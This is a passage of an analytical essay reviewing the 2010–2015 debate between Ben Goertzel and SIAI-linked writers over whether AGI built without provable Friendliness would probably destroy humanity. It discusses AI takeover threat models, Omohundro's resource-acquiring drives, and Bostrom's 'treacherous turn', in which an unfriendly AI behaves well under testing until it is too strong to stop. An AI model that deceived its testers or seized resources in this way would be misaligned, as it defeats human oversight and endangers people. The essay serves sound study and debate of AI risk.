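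Kruel also conflated different claims in his request. He defined the Scary Idea as the view that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI is highly likely to end the human race. But he also asked how likely unfriendly AI was, and explained in a footnote that a mind chosen at random would very probably not be friendly. Even if SIAI had calculated the odds for random minds perfectly, he would have learned almost nothing about real projects. And a 5 per cent risk of extinction might be enough to make Friendly AI a top priority, so the institute could have justified its priorities without defending the Scary Idea.

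One reader told Kruel that the only available probabilities came from human intuition, and that publishing them would give people who had already made up their minds something to attack. Kruel answered that he wanted a formula into which people could put their own numbers, and that he didn't need numbers that would survive academic review. Some LessWrong readers in Southern California had started on something like this, a "fault tree" showing the failures that could lead to an unfriendly AI.

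Goertzel liked Kruel's proposal but expected the result to support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency, because so little was known about the premises. For example, if the chance of a hard takeoff and the chance that such a takeoff would end badly could each be anywhere from 20 to 95 per cent, the chance of both would be anywhere from 4 to about 90 per cent.

A defender of SIAI told Goertzel that he had misunderstood its position. The defender said that an AGI designed without provable Friendliness could destroy humanity, not that it almost certainly would, and that good engineers plan for the worst. If that was SIAI's position, Goertzel had already agreed with most of it.

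Another participant thought the argument was short and that people rejected it because of cognitive biases. In this participant's version, an AI as smart as a human will improve itself if that helps its goals, and will keep doing so until it is far smarter than anyone. People can't predict something so much smarter than they are, and can't control what they can't predict. So people had "better make sure it gives a damn" about them, because it could harm them without hating them, as people do when they step on ants.

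This argument is clear and fairly persuasive, but it contains no premise about proof. It shows at most that builders must make the AI care about people, which Goertzel intended to do. Its author also had many doubts about whether Friendly AI was feasible, and said that one need only believe humans are "terminally stupid" to believe AI is dangerous.

### The dialogue of 2012

In their two-part dialogue, Muehlhauser became the first SIAI leader to address Goertzel's complaint at length. Goertzel illustrated it with Anna Salamon's guest lecture to his students at Rutgers University in 2010. By his paraphrase, she said that a superhuman AGI would almost surely destroy humanity unless its builders based it carefully on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random had practically no chance of being Friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing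 to build a random mind. She then said he must admit the risk was not zero, so it was better to be safe than sorry.

If this is accurate, Salamon supported a claim about real projects with a claim about random minds, and then retreated to a claim that almost nobody would deny. But Goertzel may have remembered the exchange as more clear-cut than it was, since in October 2010 he had described her version as less exaggerated than his commenters' versions. He also called her opening statement the Scary Idea, though a team could have an explicit theory of Friendliness, build on it carefully and test the result without proving anything.

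Goertzel said he had been through much the same argument with four other people at or close to SIAI, and with Yudkowsky. He asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition, and to do so publicly.

Muehlhauser said that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to try to formalise the arguments and then write them up for whatever he still believed. His answer was unusually honest for the head of an organisation, and it settled the dispute about whether the argument already existed.

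The two sides still had not settled which claim the argument should support. Muehlhauser offered his paper with Salamon, which says that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value". Goertzel found this almost obvious, and complained that SIAI people were far more extreme in conversation. A LessWrong reader didn't understand how Goertzel could accept the paper's statement and still reject the Scary Idea. The reader considered several explanations, such as that Goertzel trusted his own design or thought somebody else would build AGI anyway. A simpler explanation is that the paper says only that disaster "could" happen, while the Scary Idea says it is "highly likely".

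At the end of March, Kaj Sotala, then working for SIAI, tried to supply the missing argument. His *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* accepted that Goertzel had "a valid complaint" and dropped the argument about random minds. Sotala argued that even Goertzel's own plan, to build an AGI with a Friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture and raise it with care, had a very large chance of producing an unfriendly AGI.

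He reasoned that the AGI will eventually be beyond our control, and that understanding what we meant won't help unless the AGI acts on that understanding. Its concepts must therefore be very much like ours. But nobody can fully define everyday concepts, and people's behaviour is consistent with many versions of them. An AGI without human instincts for learning will probably settle on slightly wrong versions, and may then exploit the difference with catastrophic results. Its builders can't check, because they can't read its concepts directly.

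Sotala's draft addresses the right claim, because it argues that a careful upbringing isn't enough. The argument depends mostly on the premise that small differences in concepts lead to catastrophe, which needs the same support as Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile. But the draft would finally have let Goertzel say which premise he rejected.

Some of the criticism might count against the random-design claim, but it still missed Sotala's argument, because Sotala had deliberately avoided relying on that claim. One critic objected that programs picked at random mostly crash, so a random mind would be harmless, and that any mind able to improve itself without destroying itself might well have a simple rule against harming living things. The critic called this "Greenpeace by default" and admitted that it was as speculative as the view it was meant to mock.

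One critic made the more relevant objection that existing software often does what people intend without sharing their concepts. Google Maps, for example, correctly handles a request for directions to McDonald's. Sotala found this critic's comments valuable and meant to revise the draft, but SIAI kept giving him other work.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discussed the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) presented in *The Superintelligent Will*. Goertzel thought the thesis might be true "in principle" but asked who cared. He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis", that in the actual world a mind's level of intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. For instance, he doubted that a superintelligence would keep caring only about the digits of pi.

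Readers made fun of this, and one listed many ways intelligent people happily devote themselves to pi. The list shows that an intelligent mind can be interested in pi, but not how often such a mind would care about nothing else. But Goertzel offered no evidence for the Interdependency Thesis.

Muehlhauser asked him to set aside the word "intelligence" and consider any system that is very good at achieving whatever it prefers. He wrote that a superhuman AGI will "almost certainly" pursue something other than what humans want, because what humans want is complex and fragile. This was again a very strong claim, and he didn't specify whether it applied to careful builders. So the dialogue separated SIAI's beliefs from its published arguments, but it didn't consistently distinguish the claims from one another.

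They also argued over Omohundro's drives. Goertzel thought the argument worked only if many separate AIs were competing for resources. Muehlhauser said it had never required this, and he was right, since Omohundro's chess robot has no rivals. But neither of them discussed how well builders could counteract the drives, a question that matters more for Goertzel's plan.

In the final reply, Goertzel thought that both men's intuitions were much stronger than their arguments, and that SIAI's arguments supported only the statement that a superhuman AGI "might plausibly kill everyone". He admitted that his argument for his own project was equally weak, since it supported only the claim that the project might plausibly turn out well. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but that stopping someone else's takes either a really solid argument or a lot of hysteria.

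This accurately describes democratic politics, but it is poor guidance when a project could kill people who never agreed to it. Most societies, for example, require the makers of new drugs to provide evidence that they are safe.

### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he wouldn't recommend donating to SIAI. He understood SIAI to hold that an AGI will be Unfriendly unless people take great care to make its utility function Friendly, because the things humans value are a tiny part of what is possible. The conclusion is the careless-builder claim, but the reason he gave for it is about what is possible. He drew on SIAI's website and years of conversations, so he probably didn't combine the two himself.

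His first objection was more pessimistic than the Scary Idea. He imagined that SIAI had an argument it thought was airtight that its AGI would be Friendly, asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check it, and then switched the AGI on. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent. He argued that a small mistake in the definition of safety or in the AGI's model of the world would probably be fatal by SIAI's own reasoning, and that complex plans usually fail without feedback to learn from.

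Karnofsky used SIAI's belief in fragile values against SIAI's remedy. He was not defending Goertzel's AGI, which he would presumably have considered at least as dangerous if it acted on its own. But he distrusted pure theory for much the same reasons as Goertzel, since both wanted experiments before anybody gave a machine great power.

Karnofsky challenged the no-proof claim by distinguishing a tool from an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some result, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool explains it to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and shows the best one, and nothing in that process would lead it to trick a driver into taking it. He thought an AGI that worked this way would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, even one built using the best available theory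 of Friendliness.

People racing for power might still turn the tool into an agent. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would hardly stop to use a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was to prevent this through security measures. Such recklessness fits the danger that Goertzel had distinguished from the Scary Idea.

SIAI answered Karnofsky more directly than it had answered Goertzel. Muehlhauser wrote that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the institute hadn't clearly addressed in writing. Yudkowsky set out to discuss only the point about tools in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, but he remarked there that doom is guaranteed for those who try to do without proofs. That remark made Goertzel's version of SIAI's view look fairly accurate.

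Karnofsky also rejected the argument, which supporters had fallen back on in 2010, that even a tiny chance of being right would justify SIAI's work. He noted that prominent people at the institute seemed to reject it too.

### Bostrom's book and Goertzel's answer

In 2010, Goertzel named Bostrom as one of several knowledgeable people who didn't accept the Scary Idea. When a LessWrong reader asked for a reference, someone cited an older paper in which Bostrom urged caution. Another reader objected that the question was whether Bostrom thought projects like Goertzel's would *probably* end the human race without a prior theory of Friendliness. In the discussion of Kruel's request, a participant recalled that Bostrom had put the risk of existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent if people developed AI by 2100. If that was right, Goertzel was correct that Bostrom didn't accept the Scary Idea.

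Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a chapter on whether doom is the default outcome. The chapter argues that human extinction could easily follow from the creation of the first superintelligence, because it may become powerful enough to shape the whole future, could easily have goals unlike ours, and would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit.

The chapter's argument for expecting strange goals is practical and doesn't depend on a random draw. Bostrom argued that a simple, meaningless goal is easier to program than a humane one, so a programmer who mainly wants to get the AI working will choose the simple one. This supports the careless-builder claim. He then argued that people who test their AI are also in danger, because an unfriendly AI that is intelligent enough will behave well until it is too strong to stop, which he called the "treacherous turn". This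 directly challenges Goertzel's plan, but it still doesn't show that most careful projects would end in disaster.

In a review, Brundage (2015) judged the book markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature, which had consisted mostly of conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. This suggests that Goertzel and Kruel were right to ask for a better statement of the case.

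Bostrom's *Superintelligence* didn't end the disputes over what people were claiming. *Varieties of Doom*, a later LessWrong essay, criticises Bostrom for supposing that AIs won't understand what we mean before they are superintelligent. A commenter objected that the essay's own quotation says the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". The reply was that the criticised view comes from the book's general impression, not from any one passage. Goertzel had also reconstructed SIAI's argument from a general impression, but with more excuse, because nobody had yet written the argument down.

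Goertzel's *Superintelligence* (2015), which shares its main title with Bostrom's book, compared Bostrom's ideas with Yudkowsky's. Goertzel now granted that their arguments had some logical foundation, but he objected that they often discussed worst-case arguments as if these showed that disaster was likely. He also thought that they described dangers specific to reward-maximising AI and wrongly attributed them to AI in general. These objections are more precise than his old complaint about random minds, and each identifies a step that a defender would have to justify.

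Goertzel's old reply that nobody builds a random mind would not answer the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares either, because the book's main argument is about training. His suggestion that intelligence and goals develop together would be relevant only with evidence about how they do so in the AIs people train.

### Which arguments met the claims they were aimed at

| Argument | Claim it bears on | Claim people used it for or against |
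|---|---|---|
| Few possible minds are friendly | Random-design | For the no-proof claim |
| Nobody builds a random mind | Random-design, and whether it matters to real projects | Against the no-proof claim |
| Untested software has bugs | Careless-builder | For the no-proof claim |
| Hasty builders may make a dangerous AGI | Careless-builder | For the Scary Idea, by which Goertzel meant the no-proof claim |
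| Even a small risk of extinction is too much | None of the three | For the no-proof claim |
| There are many degrees of care between hope and proof | No-proof | Against the no-proof claim |
| A carefully raised AGI would still learn our concepts wrongly | No-proof | For the no-proof claim |
| Random programs mostly crash | Random-design | Against Sotala's claim about carefully raised AGIs |
| Even a well-checked proof would probably fail | Whether a proof is enough | Against SIAI's plan to build Friendly AI |

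### Did they simply disagree about takeoff and testing?

A rival explanation is that the two sides understood each other quite well but disagreed about the facts. Goertzel's essay gives this some support. He wrote that building and studying early AGIs was a sensible plan unless there was too great a risk that they would take off and destroy everyone, and that he just didn't believe in that risk. Better definitions would not have resolved this disagreement about takeoff and testing.

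Other people identified the same point of disagreement. Yudkowsky first referred Kruel to the debate about takeoff. In the discussion of Kruel's request, one reader suggested that AGI researchers imagined a project like the Manhattan Project, with plenty of resources for safety, because they saw every day how hard their work was. The reader thought SIAI's supporters imagined a few people in a basement, like the Wright brothers, who stumble on the last missing idea and have no resources for safety. Others replied that a first prototype usually achieves little, and that decades of further work often follow.

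Hanson and Karnofsky could each disagree with SIAI without misunderstanding it. Hanson doubted that there would be a local takeoff, and thought that even if one happened, the machine's creators would have only a remote chance of constraining it with a provably friendly design. Karnofsky questioned whether AGI would be as powerful as SIAI implied, one of the points collected in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*.

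But disagreement over whether a takeoff would happen can't explain the whole dispute, because Goertzel also expected one. He had written an article called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable", and he mostly agreed with Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper, including its claim that an intelligence explosion had a good chance of following human-level AI. Another critic of the Scary Idea, in Kruel's thread, strongly suspected that a hard takeoff was extremely likely once an AGI was as capable as a smart computer scientist, unless its builders had given it goals that worked against this. These critics disagreed with SIAI about how early a takeoff could begin and what kind of mind would go through it.

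A disagreement only about takeoff and testing also doesn't explain why Goertzel kept hearing about random minds. In that case, people would naturally have answered his question by saying that his AGI might take off before he had learned enough from it. By his account, they instead told him for years that a random mind would not be Friendly. His account is one-sided, since he is the source for nearly all of these conversations, but the published comments follow the same pattern, and Sotala and Muehlhauser both took his complaint seriously.

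One LessWrong reader of the dialogue thought the two sides were imagining different kinds of AI. SIAI's supporters tended to think of an AGI as a program built from a mathematical theory of decision-making, while Goertzel thought of something roughly half program and half person. A person can learn values from other people, but a program has only the values somebody puts into it. The reader advised each side to start from the specific kind of AI the other had in mind.

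This would have helped by turning the dispute into questions about a particular design. For Goertzel's artificial toddler, they could have asked how much it would absorb from its teachers, and whether it would be intelligent enough to teach its makers something about AGI ethics before it could take off.
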